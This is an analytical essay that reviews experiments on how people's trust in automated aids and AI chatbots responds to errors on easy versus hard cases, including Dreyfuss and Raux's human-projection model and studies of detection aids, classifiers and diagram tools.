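| Group | Sensitivity (d′) | Time to report a failure (seconds) |
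|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Aid with false alarms, 60% reliable | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Aid with misses, 60% reliable | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Students with the miss-prone aid came close to the best policy. They agreed with every true alarm, as quickly as students with the perfect aid did, and accepted only 5% of the misses. Students with the false-alarm aid did much worse than students with no aid. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid, and still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

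When the false-alarm aid was silent, and therefore certain to be right, its users were worse at holding the ball than users of the perfect aid, which the theory of separate effects rules out. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were watching the gauge unnecessarily. They conclude that misses reduced only reliance on silence, whereas false alarms also reduced compliance with alarms.

When the false-alarm aid was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as the 93% for the perfect aid. They accepted its silence when they answered, but seem to have kept checking. As with the mine-hunting aid, relying on a single measure would have been misleading. Each group had only eight students, the researchers dropped one from the miss-prone group, and the difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

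One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer for their result is that false alarms did more damage because they were easier to notice. This would bring the result closer to the 2006 studies of easy errors. A user can recognise a false alarm as soon as they check the gauge, but may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all. Conspicuous errors might then lower trust in the whole system, including the part that works. Madhavan and colleagues varied easiness separately from the type of error, so if easy misses in their task were as noticeable as easy false alarms, we would expect the two to have similar effects.

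The tasks differed in another way that could also explain the results. Students in the gauge experiment had a second job, and much of the harm from distrust appeared there, because they looked away from the ball to check the gauge. People who only look for targets have no other work to neglect. Two types of error could look equally harmful in a simple detection task but do quite different amounts of harm when an analyst is also answering the phone.

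False alarms are not always worse than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported experiments in which student pilots performed a steering task while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. An aid that was right on 75% of 80 aircraft warned them of conflicts. It made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with its warnings but steered better, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that aids prone to misses should be avoided.

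The results may disagree partly because the aids' false-alarm rates differed. The false-alarm aid in the gauge experiment raised an alarm on 80% of trials without a failure, compared with 47% for the pilots' aid and 24% for the mine-hunting aid at its more liberal setting. Knocton and colleagues found no significant difference in detection performance or confidence between that setting and the more cautious one. False alarms may do little harm until they are very frequent, but three experiments with different tasks and users cannot establish the rate at which they become harmful.

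Researchers are still running experiments on this question. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied how an aid's bias towards one type of error affects trust and use in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), Yusuke Yamani, one of the researchers, had already drawn a lesson for designers from the group's work, that error bias can systematically change how much people depend on an aid. That conclusion is closer to the result of the gauge experiment than to the 2006 finding of similar effects.

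Yamani also criticises earlier experiments for error rates of around 30%, which he considers unrealistically high, and the gauge experiment's rate was 40%. People who see an aid fail every third trial soon stop being surprised. In real use, an analyst might see one obvious miss in a month, and none of these experiments reproduces that.

### When the errors happen

Trust also depends on when errors occur. For *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, a doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Sanchez (2006) had younger and older adults steer a simulated farm vehicle by hand while an imperfect system warned them of possible collisions. The system made errors throughout the session for some participants, and only in the first half or only in the second half for others.

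People trusted the system less and judged it less reliable when its errors were more recent. Two aids with the same number of errors can therefore get different ratings if one made its errors later. An experiment on easy errors has to spread easy and hard errors evenly over the session. Otherwise an aid that missed its easy targets near the end would lose extra trust because of when it missed them.

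Giving recent errors more weight makes sense when the aid or the scenes may have changed. If a detector has just received a software update, or if snow has fallen on terrain it was trained on in summer, last week's errors predict its performance better than last year's. When the software and the scenes have not changed, old errors are as informative as new ones. An analyst who has just seen the detector miss a tank on open ground should therefore first ask whether either has changed.

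Sanchez also found that the type of error affected people's behaviour differently depending on whether the alarm was sounding, which fits the distinction between complying with an alarm and relying on its silence. Older adults adjusted to the system's characteristics but took longer than younger adults. People with experience of agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the system's alarms. This is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to professional analysts, who may begin with less trust in a detector and so lose less of it when the detector fails.

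### Telling users where an aid fails

Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators about an aid's specific functional limitations, so that they can judge where it is more accurate than they are. In the invented example, knowing that the easy-error detector fails on easy photographs and is dependable on hard ones would be enough to raise the analyst's score from 150 to 200, without any change to the detector.

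The explanations in the 2003 Fort Sill studies raised trust in the aid whether or not that trust was warranted. Giving users separate error rates for easy and hard images would instead let them trust a detector on some images and overrule it on others.

To supply those rates, a developer has to sort the test images by how well unaided people do on them, then count the detector's misses and false alarms in each group.

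## Mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot: why easy failures weigh more

In the 2006 experiments, an aid's failures on easy trials lowered participants' opinion of its advice on difficult ones. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. They worked out what people would have to believe about a machine for its failures on easy tasks to count for more than its failures on hard ones. They then tested whether people hold such beliefs, using school mathematics problems and a chatbot that answers parents' questions.

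### One ability and one scale of difficulty

In their model, a person watches an agent, either human or machine, attempt tasks and tries to judge how good it is. The person assumes that the agent has a single ability, θ, for all tasks of a certain kind, and that each task has a single difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. Test designers make similar assumptions in item response theory, a standard method for scoring large school examinations.

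Human projection enters through the difficulty. People know roughly what other people find hard, but they rarely know what a machine finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people fill the gap with a weighted mix:

perceived machine difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × machine difficulty

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a photograph has a human difficulty of 10 and a machine difficulty of 60. Someone with a λ of 0.8 thinks its difficulty for the machine is 20, and will be surprised when the machine fails. Someone with a λ of 0 would know that the photograph was hard for the machine.

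Dreyfuss and Raux derive this mix by modeling a person who first guesses that the machine finds the same problems difficult as humans do, then corrects that guess with noisy information about the machine. The noisier the information, the larger λ is. A user who has no idea how a detector works will therefore rely almost entirely on human difficulty, which is sensible given how little they know. Telling users where an aid fails, as Madhavan and colleagues recommend, should lower λ.

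### Why an easy failure is stronger evidence

Item response theory often uses a logistic curve to turn ability and difficulty into a chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

The chance of failure is 1 − p, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(θ − δ)). Take a sound aid with ability θ₁ and a poor aid with a lower ability θ₂. The sound aid's failure rate divided by the poor aid's is

R = [1 + exp(θ₂ − δ)] / [1 + exp(θ₁ − δ)]

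On very easy tasks, both exponentials are so large that the 1s hardly matter, so R is close to exp(θ₂ − θ₁), which is below 1. On very hard tasks, both exponentials are close to zero and R is close to 1. Between these extremes, R rises steadily with difficulty.

For example, let θ₁ be 2 and θ₂ be 0. On tasks of difficulty −2, the sound aid fails 1.8% of the time and the poor aid 11.9%, so R is 0.15. On tasks of difficulty 2, they fail 50% and 88.1% of the time, so R is 0.57. Even the sound aid often fails hard tasks, so failing one is weak evidence that an aid is poor, while failing an easy task is much stronger evidence.

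The preprint states this condition with the inequality reversed. As written, the ratio of the abler agent's failure rate to the weaker agent's falls as tasks get harder. This contradicts the paper's prediction that easy failures lower beliefs more. The logistic curve also violates the condition as written, though Dreyfuss and Raux cite it as satisfying all their assumptions. Replacing ≤ with ≥ gives the result they predict.

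The slip may come from mixing up percentage points and proportions. Between the easy and hard tasks in the example, the sound aid's failure rate rises less than the poor aid's in percentage points (48 against 76) but more in proportion (about 28-fold against about sevenfold). Bayes' rule depends on the proportions. The experiments test the prediction itself, so the slip does not affect them.

### How far belief should fall

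By Bayes' rule, the odds that the aid is sound after a failure are the odds before it multiplied by R. Someone who is 80% sure that an aid is sound starts with odds of 4 to 1. The table shows how sure they should be after one failure, using invented but plausible failure rates.

| The failure | Sound aid's failure rate | Poor aid's failure rate | R | Belief that the aid is sound, after starting at 80% |
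|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an easy case, where failures follow human difficulty | 2% | 20% | 0.10 | 29% |
| On a hard case, where failures follow human difficulty | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 67% |
| On any case, where failures are unrelated to human difficulty | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 57% |

If the rates in the upper two rows are right, users should lose much more trust after an easy failure than after a hard one. If the bottom row is right, both kinds of failure should lower trust to 57%. A user who wrongly applies the upper rows to such an aid drops to 29% after an easy failure and stays at 67% after a hard one. Human projection therefore makes people too forgiving of hard failures as well as too harsh about easy ones.

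A stronger reaction to failures on easy cases is justified only if the ratio of the poor aid's failure rate to the sound aid's is higher on easy cases than on hard ones. This may not hold even when both aids' errors follow human difficulty. Suppose the sound aid fails on 5% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones, and the poor aid fails on 15% and 45%. Both aids fail three times as often on hard cases, but R is one third for both easy and hard cases, so belief falls to 57% after either kind of failure.

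It also depends on the aid having a single ability. An aid could have separate abilities for clear and cluttered images, and fail on clear ones for a reason that doesn't affect how well it handles cluttered ones. The easy-error detector in the earlier invented example was like this.

Even when a large fall in trust is justified, it may not be a good reason to give up the aid. With the failure rates in the upper two rows, a user who is 80% sure that the aid is sound should expect it to be right on 76% of hard cases. That falls to 66% after an easy failure and 73% after a hard one, both well above guessing.

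In this example, a success changes the user's belief much less than a failure does, but a success on a hard case raises it more than a success on an easy one. To get from 29% back to about 80%, the user would need to see 12 correct answers in a row on easy cases, or eight on hard cases.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether people think like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, an international school test. The problems ranged from fourth grade to the end of high school. An average of about 41 adults recruited online attempted each problem, and the researchers defined its human difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. People answered about 95% of the easiest tenth of problems correctly and about 21% of the hardest tenth.

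The researchers then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, and its errors were not significantly related to how difficult people found the problems. Its fitted success rate falls by only about 7 percentage points from the easiest tenth of problems to the hardest tenth, while people's success rate falls by 74 points.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT had done on a selection of problems, and 222 others predicted how a randomly chosen human had done. Participants solved each problem themselves before giving the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the human had solved it, and they earned small bonuses for accuracy. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions did not mention difficulty.

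Participants gave ChatGPT an average 80% chance of answering correctly and a human 64%. About 43% of predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, which resembles the perfect automation schema. But predictions about ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for humans, by about a third of a percentage point for each point of difficulty, compared with two thirds of a point for predictions about humans. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

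The shallower slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another reason, that people think machines are better at mathematics in general. In their data, the slope for the tenth of participants most optimistic about humans was nearly the same as the slope for everyone who predicted ChatGPT's performance.

### How much one failure changed their minds

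The researchers then measured how people's beliefs changed after seeing a single result. Each participant predicted how an agent would do on one hard problem. They then saw how the same agent had done on a different problem, from either the easiest or the hardest group, and made a new prediction for the original problem. In this part, 809 participants judged ChatGPT and 231 judged humans.

Belief fell more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one. The table gives the estimated effects. The last column shows the effect per point of difficulty multiplied by the average difference in difficulty between the easy and hard problems, which was 68 points for failures and 80 for successes.

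| Agent | Result shown | Effect on belief per point of difficulty | Gap between an easy and a hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Failure | 0.076 | About 5 percentage points |
| Human | Failure | 0.159 | About 11 percentage points |
| ChatGPT | Success | 0.164 | About 13 percentage points |
| Human | Success | 0.205 | About 16 percentage points |

The 5-point gap after failures by ChatGPT is the relevant one for detection aids and the smallest of the four. Its standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 1 to 9 points. The invented aids above would justify a gap of about 8 points on hard cases, so the participants' reaction was not extreme. It was still a mistake for this model, because its failures on easy problems were no more informative than its failures on hard ones.

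Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the gap is small because people may also reason directly from one problem to a similar one. Failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, but participants may have discounted it because the problem they had to predict was hard. Solving a hard problem is both stronger evidence of ability and more relevant to another hard problem, which would explain the larger gap after successes.

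These results concern beliefs, which can shift by 5 points without changing what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard tasks.

### Sixty decisions about whom to ask

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can keep people from learning what an aid is good at, even after they have used it many times. They analyse what they call the medium run using a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a person's choice is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that choice as well as their assumptions about the world allow.

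Suppose a manager assigns easy and hard tasks to people or to an AI, and fully projects human difficulty onto the AI (λ = 1). The AI is better than people on hard tasks and worse on easy ones, so the manager should use it only for the hard ones. But once the manager sees it beat people on hard tasks, they conclude that it has more ability and must be better on easy tasks too. They then use it for everything or, if its results on easy tasks are bad enough, for nothing. In this model, using the AI for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium, even when it is the best policy.

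Never using the AI is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never uses it sees no results that could change their mind. The same could happen to anyone who switches off an aid after an embarrassing failure, since they will never see the hard cases it gets right.

In one experiment, the researchers chose 30 easy problems, marked in blue, and 30 hard ones, marked in green. Humans had a success rate of 78% on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI had a success rate of 66% on both. For each problem, participants chose a human or the AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded, earning three cents for each success. Finally, for a larger bonus, they chose one of the two to do 20 more problems, ten of each colour.

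Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if typed, and descriptions in the active voice. The other half saw it presented as a "black box" with no human features, which the researchers expected to discourage projection.

The best choice was to use the AI for green problems and a human for blue ones. At the end, 73% of the 58 participants with the black box did this, compared with 55% of the 59 with Morgan. Another 34% of participants with Morgan used the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box.

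Participants would get about 13.2 of the 20 final problems right by using the AI throughout, compared with about 14.4 by making the best choice, so some may have over-adopted it because doing so was simple and nearly as good. Presenting the AI as a black box also lowered participants' opinion of it before they had seen any results, which by itself could make them less willing to use it for everything. The difference between the two presentations remained when the researchers adjusted for those initial opinions.

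An earlier, larger sample of 309 people gives better evidence that projection was involved. After the 60 decisions, participants who thought Morgan was good at easy problems still tended to think it was good at hard ones. Among those with the black box, the two beliefs were no longer significantly related.

The black box also reduced full adoption in the earlier sample, but it did not make the best choice more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which colour was harder for humans. For the follow-up sample, which produced the adoption figures above, the researchers told people that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. With that information, the black box also made the best choice more common, so the improvement depended on people knowing which problems were hard.

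In this experiment, projection led people to use the AI too much, because they had seen it do well on hard problems. In the 2006 experiments, people relied too little on an aid that had failed on easy trials. Projection can cause either mistake, depending on which results people see.

### Equally useless answers from a chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, an AI chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting advice website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. The website's staff have checked these answers, and Dewey does not write new ones, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a question the parent did not ask.

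Some of these mistakes look more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food. But the baby food answer is much stranger, because it isn't about car seats.

The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations and found pairs in which two parents had asked the same question in different words and got useless answers. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other.

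A further 905 current or expecting parents each read five chatbot conversations. Everyone first saw the same three useful answers, then two useless ones. The useless answers came from more reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and less reasonable ones for 454. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale.

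Estimated performance and trust both fell after the useless answers. When the misunderstanding was less reasonable, the fall was 80% larger for estimated performance and 75% larger for trust. At the end, participants could take a link to either the chatbot or a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

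The researchers also matched internet addresses to check who used the chatbot in the following three weeks. In the two groups, 1.3% and 3.3% did, or about 6 and 15 people. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few users it adds little to the evidence from the choice of links.

The tests with mathematics problems varied which tasks the AI failed on, but this experiment kept the questions in each pair the same and varied how strange the failure looked. The closest comparison for a detector would be between a false alarm on a tank-shaped barn and one on an empty field.

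Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strangeness of Dewey's mistakes should not have mattered, because its measure of similarity differs from a human's and most of its answers are very useful. The participants had seen only five answers, so they had little way of knowing this. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might well have a worse method of matching questions than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Given what the participants knew, a larger drop in trust may have been reasonable, even though it was mistaken in Dewey's case. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection a bias, since relying on how humans would perform may be entirely rational for someone with little information.

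In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that developers who train an AI on human ratings of its answers might give more weight to mistakes that do more damage to trust. This should make people more willing to use the AI, but a detection aid that made subtle mistakes instead of obvious ones could help them less, because users can catch the obvious ones.

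### Whether newer models fail where people fail

ChatGPT 3.5's score of 82% describes one model in August 2023, and Dreyfuss and Raux say they do not intend it as a general claim about AI. It was not typical of the three models they tested. They also gave the 414 problems to GPT-4, a stronger model from the same company, and to Bard, Google's chatbot. Bard's success rate fell by about 22 percentage points between the easiest and hardest tenths of the problems. GPT-4's fell by about 7 points from a much higher starting level, a decline of borderline statistical significance.

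Comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT 3.5 gives a rough real-world version of the worked example. According to the fitted lines, GPT-4 failed about 2.5% of the easiest tenth of problems and 10% of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT 3.5 failed about 16% and 23%. Suppose a person is 80% sure they are using GPT-4, and the only alternative is ChatGPT 3.5. Seeing it fail one of the easiest problems should lower their confidence to about 39%, and seeing it fail one of the hardest should lower it to about 63%. These percentages are approximate because the published slopes are rounded, but rounding could not remove the difference.

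ChatGPT 3.5's errors were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems, but GPT-4 hardly ever failed on easy ones, so an easy failure was still good evidence that one was using ChatGPT 3.5. The participants knew that they were predicting ChatGPT, but probably few knew how good it was. Their stronger reaction to easy failures was not justified for ChatGPT 3.5, but it would have helped them tell the two models apart.

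Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer language models, to some extent, make more errors on problems that people find harder. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found a correlation of −0.52 between how difficult people rated a problem and the models' average accuracy on it. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, such as judging how similar two texts are in meaning, and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.47. The *HUME* figures compare whole tasks, so they do not establish that people and models fail on the same individual cases.

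The relation also depends heavily on the subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations between 0.32 and 0.56 for one set of school reading questions, but negative correlations for some fourth-grade history questions. Larger models were not clearly more like people than smaller ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites other studies in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and little of it on others.

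*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools earlier studies on scoring pupils' short written answers, reports a less encouraging result. It found that models did not reliably score badly the answers on which human markers disagreed, and it warns against assuming that machines and humans have the same difficulties. But markers may disagree because the marking rules are vague rather than because the question is hard, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of errors.

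*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) suggests that developers should not rely on a model to identify which cases people find easy instead of testing unaided people. GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions were for students had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real figures, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data.

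*The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct, and gives several models' scores on puzzles of different difficulty. Models generally did better on puzzles that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than most of the others, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Someone who expected it to fail wherever people fail would have ignored a lot of correct advice.

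The same scores can be used to check whether failing an easy puzzle is stronger evidence of a weaker model than failing a hard one. Aya Expanse is a language model that comes in a larger and a smaller version. On the 57 puzzles that all three human judgments got right, the larger version failed 53% of the time and the smaller one 74%. On the 43 that all three got wrong, they failed 82% and 91% of the time. R is therefore 0.72 for easy puzzles and 0.91 for hard ones, in line with the logistic curve. Someone who was 80% sure of having the larger version should fall to 74% after an easy failure and 78% after a hard one. These figures are close because both versions fail on most puzzles, even the easy ones. An easy failure can be strong evidence against an aid only if a good aid would rarely make it.

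## Two later tests that disagree

Two more experiments compared errors on easy cases with errors on hard ones and got different results. In one, people judged a classifier less accurate when its mistakes fell on easy cases. In the other, people bid about the same amount for the chance to use an AI tool whichever kind of error they had seen.

The second experiment was larger, tied money to people's answers and was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their predictions before collecting data. But its null result is less certain than it looks, and the first experiment's positive result may only reflect which mistakes people noticed.

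### Jackets, laptops and the mistakes people notice

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, used sentences that people had written to describe a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy. The researchers knew which product each sentence described, so they could check every answer. They asked 54 people to sort 129 sentences by product, with at least ten people judging each one. A sentence counted as easy if everyone got it right, as difficult if about 70–80% did, and as impossible if about 40–60% did, as with "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

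The researchers then wrote the output of three imaginary classifiers by hand. Each classifier labelled the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind, and got 8 wrong, so each was 73% accurate. The first made all its mistakes on easy sentences, the second on difficult ones and the third on impossible ones. Forty-five people saw each classifier's labels. They said whether they agreed with each label, without being told the right answers, and at the end estimated how many of the 30 labels were correct. The table gives the averages, with accuracy converted into mistakes out of 30.

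| Where the 8 mistakes fell | Labels participants rejected | Mistakes they estimated afterwards | Accuracy they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 | 78% |

Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy to be 7 percentage points lower when its mistakes were on easy sentences than when they were on difficult ones, with a plausible range of about 1 to 13 points. The labels they rejected suggest that they missed many of the mistakes on harder sentences, and so were unlikely to count them against the classifier. They spotted nearly every wrong label on an easy sentence, but accepted at least 3.8 of the 8 wrong labels on difficult sentences and at least 4.7 of the 8 on impossible ones. Several wrote that they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

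These figures give no evidence that an easy mistake counts for more than a difficult one once people have noticed both. Participants who saw easy mistakes estimated slightly fewer errors than the number of labels they had rejected, while the other two groups estimated more. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people recall obvious mistakes more readily. That may be true, but the number of rejected labels can explain the gap without it. Participants also rated the classifier on a seven-point scale, where the difference between easy and difficult mistakes (5.29 against 5.49) was not statistically significant.

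Hard cases lowered opinions even when the classifier got them right. People gave an average estimate of 82% to a classifier that made no mistakes on the same 30 sentences, compared with 95% for one that made no mistakes on 30 easy sentences. Similarly, analysts who mostly search difficult terrain may underrate a good detector because they doubt many of its correct answers.

The researchers did not tell participants whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to machines in particular. Still, participants blamed the wrong labels on the same things that had made the sentences hard for them, such as vague wording, which resembles human projection.

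### Ten diagrams and a bid

Anthis and colleagues tested people's use of a tool more directly in a study presented in April 2026. They recruited 577 US adults online, with quotas for age, gender and race. Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams like those in project plans. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of the intended result and the written instruction to the tool, and earned 10 cents if they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed. The simplest diagram was a row of three linked items, and the most complex had seven items and a fork or similar complication.

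The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. For half the participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for the other half on the most complex. Everyone then saw a summary of the results, such as the percentage of errors.

In the second part, participants saw eight new sketches and bid on each one for the chance to use the tool. They received 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram from their own written instruction. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because the bid affects whether a person buys but not the price, the best bid is what using the tool is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average winnings, that is 50 cents times the probability of success.

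Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues report the difference between simple and complex diagrams as $0.01 rather than $0.02, presumably because of rounding, with a standard error of $0.01 and a p-value of 0.161. The intervals below are rough because the published figures are rounded to the cent.

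| Comparison | Difference in mean bid | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One error instead of three | 3 cents higher | 0.5 to 5.5 cents |
| Three errors instead of five | 2 cents higher | 0 to 4 cents |
| Errors on complex diagrams instead of simple ones | 1 cent higher | −1 to 3 cents |

The bottom interval includes zero, but it also includes 2 or 3 cents, the drop caused by the tool making three errors instead of one. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of easy errors unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect of that size.

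The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, nearly as large as the gap between one error and five. If the true difference were 1 cent, an experiment of this precision would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to the usual 80% would take roughly 3,600 people.

The bids also only weakly reflected what people had learned. If participants cared only about average winnings, their mean bids implied a 54% chance of success after one error and 42% after five, while the tool's success rates in the demonstrations were 90% and 50%. Some people may have bid low because they disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write a good instruction. In the mathematics experiment, ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem lowered belief about 5 percentage points more than its failure on a hard one. A 5-point gap would change the best bid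 by 2.5 cents, and actual bids by less than 1 cent if they responded as weakly to beliefs as they did to the tool's record. Both figures fall within the interval.

Two of the other preregistered tests add little. Anthis and colleagues expected the gap between easy and hard errors to grow with the number of errors, and it did not. But the design made this growth less likely, because the contrast in difficulty shrank as errors were added. The study compared the simplest diagram with the most complex when there was one error, and the simpler half of the diagrams with the more complex half when there were five.

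They also tested whether a set of easy errors was at least as bad as a set of hard errors with two more in it, within a margin of 5 cents. Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones. But two extra errors cost only 2 or 3 cents, so the easy errors could have passed even if difficulty made no difference.

### What people said, and a subgroup

Errors on easy cases did affect what participants said about AI. Before and after the experiment, they answered four questions about how well they expected to perform with AI, such as whether it made them more productive. The change in their answers was 0.09 points less favourable after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (standard error 0.05, p = 0.036).

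That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The measure was also supplementary, and its questions were about AI in general, not the diagram tool. The result is weak evidence of a small effect.

An exploratory analysis found a much larger difference among participants who said they rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. When the tool made five errors, these people bid roughly 10 cents more if the errors were on complex diagrams than if they were on simple ones. Participants who read or watched more about AI showed no such gap. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's model, in which people who know less about a machine rely more on how hard tasks are for humans.

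But Anthis and colleagues had not predicted this subgroup result, and it appeared in only one of the three error conditions, though they did correct for the many comparisons they ran. The reported standard error also looks too small. The comparison across all 577 people had a standard error of about 1 cent, so the comparison between heavy and low consumers within one condition of about 96 people should have one at least 2.4 times as large, but it is also reported as about 1 cent. If the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent observations, the true standard error would be up to 2.8 times as large as reported, and the subgroup result might no longer be statistically significant. The result needs to be tested in a new sample.

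### Stated trust and paid use

The tests may disagree because Papenmeier and colleagues asked participants for an opinion, while Anthis and colleagues asked them for money. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence and found that, on average, people who trusted automation more were only slightly more likely to depend on it. When researchers made an aid more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A modest effect on trust ratings could therefore be hard to see in how people use an aid.

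*Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between users' trust and how often they accepted an AI's advice. But it grouped interactions by trust level and compared the group averages, which removes most of the differences between individuals. If trust explained only 4% of the variation in what people do (a correlation of 0.2), averages over 100 interactions at each trust level would still show a correlation of about 0.9. Trust can therefore be a poor predictor of what one analyst will do even when these group correlations are high.

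People are also poor at predicting their own use of AI, especially on easy tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI with how often they did. The two differed significantly on 8 of 12 easy tasks and 3 of 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% then did.

The difference between stated trust and use cannot be the whole explanation, though, because errors also changed people's behaviour. In the 2006 experiments, participants disagreed more with an aid that had failed on easy trials, and fewer people chose a link to the parenting chatbot after it made odder mistakes.

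### Other differences between the experiments

The tool's errors on complex diagrams were not errors on hard tasks in the usual sense. Most people could draw a diagram with seven items, although it takes longer than drawing one with three, and they could certainly see whether the tool's version matched the sketch. Participants said that more complex diagrams would generally take more attempts with the tool, but they never drew one by hand, so they had no failure of their own to compare with the tool's.

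This also means that both kinds of error were equally visible in the diagram task, unlike in the sentence task, where participants accepted about half of the difficult mistakes. If easy errors reduce trust in an aid mainly because people notice them, making every error plain should shrink the effect, and that is roughly what happened. The summary of results would have shrunk it further, because participants who had just read that the tool failed on 30% of diagrams did not need to rely on their memory of which failures stood out.

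Noticing cannot explain everything either. Dreyfuss and Raux told their participants whether ChatGPT had succeeded or failed, and easy failures still lowered beliefs more.

Finally, participants in the bidding experiment watched the tool fail but did not have to work around its failures. An image analyst has to delete the box on the empty road and draw one around the missed tank, and this difference could matter a good deal. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) gave people a simulated object detector. Some adjusted its boxes, and others only said whether its classifications were right. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the detector less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not they believed it was learning from their corrections. All groups thought it was getting worse, although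 its accuracy never changed. The experiment did not compare easy with hard errors, so it is still unclear whether correcting an easy error damages trust more than correcting a hard one.

### Matching expectations, and having a clear pattern

Anthis and colleagues explain their null result by separating two properties of an AI's errors. Alignment is how well the pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about where the tool succeeds and fails. Alignment helps produce clarity because a user whose expectations are right can generalise from a few examples, but people can also reach clarity through long experience or because the pattern is easy to spot. For example, an analyst would not expect a detector to miss every vehicle in snow and nothing else, but after a week of snow would know exactly when to ignore it.

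In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams fit expectations poorly but were probably as clear as errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues showed the diagrams in rough order of complexity, either rising or falling, so that participants could see the pattern. They suspect this is why the kind of error mattered so little.

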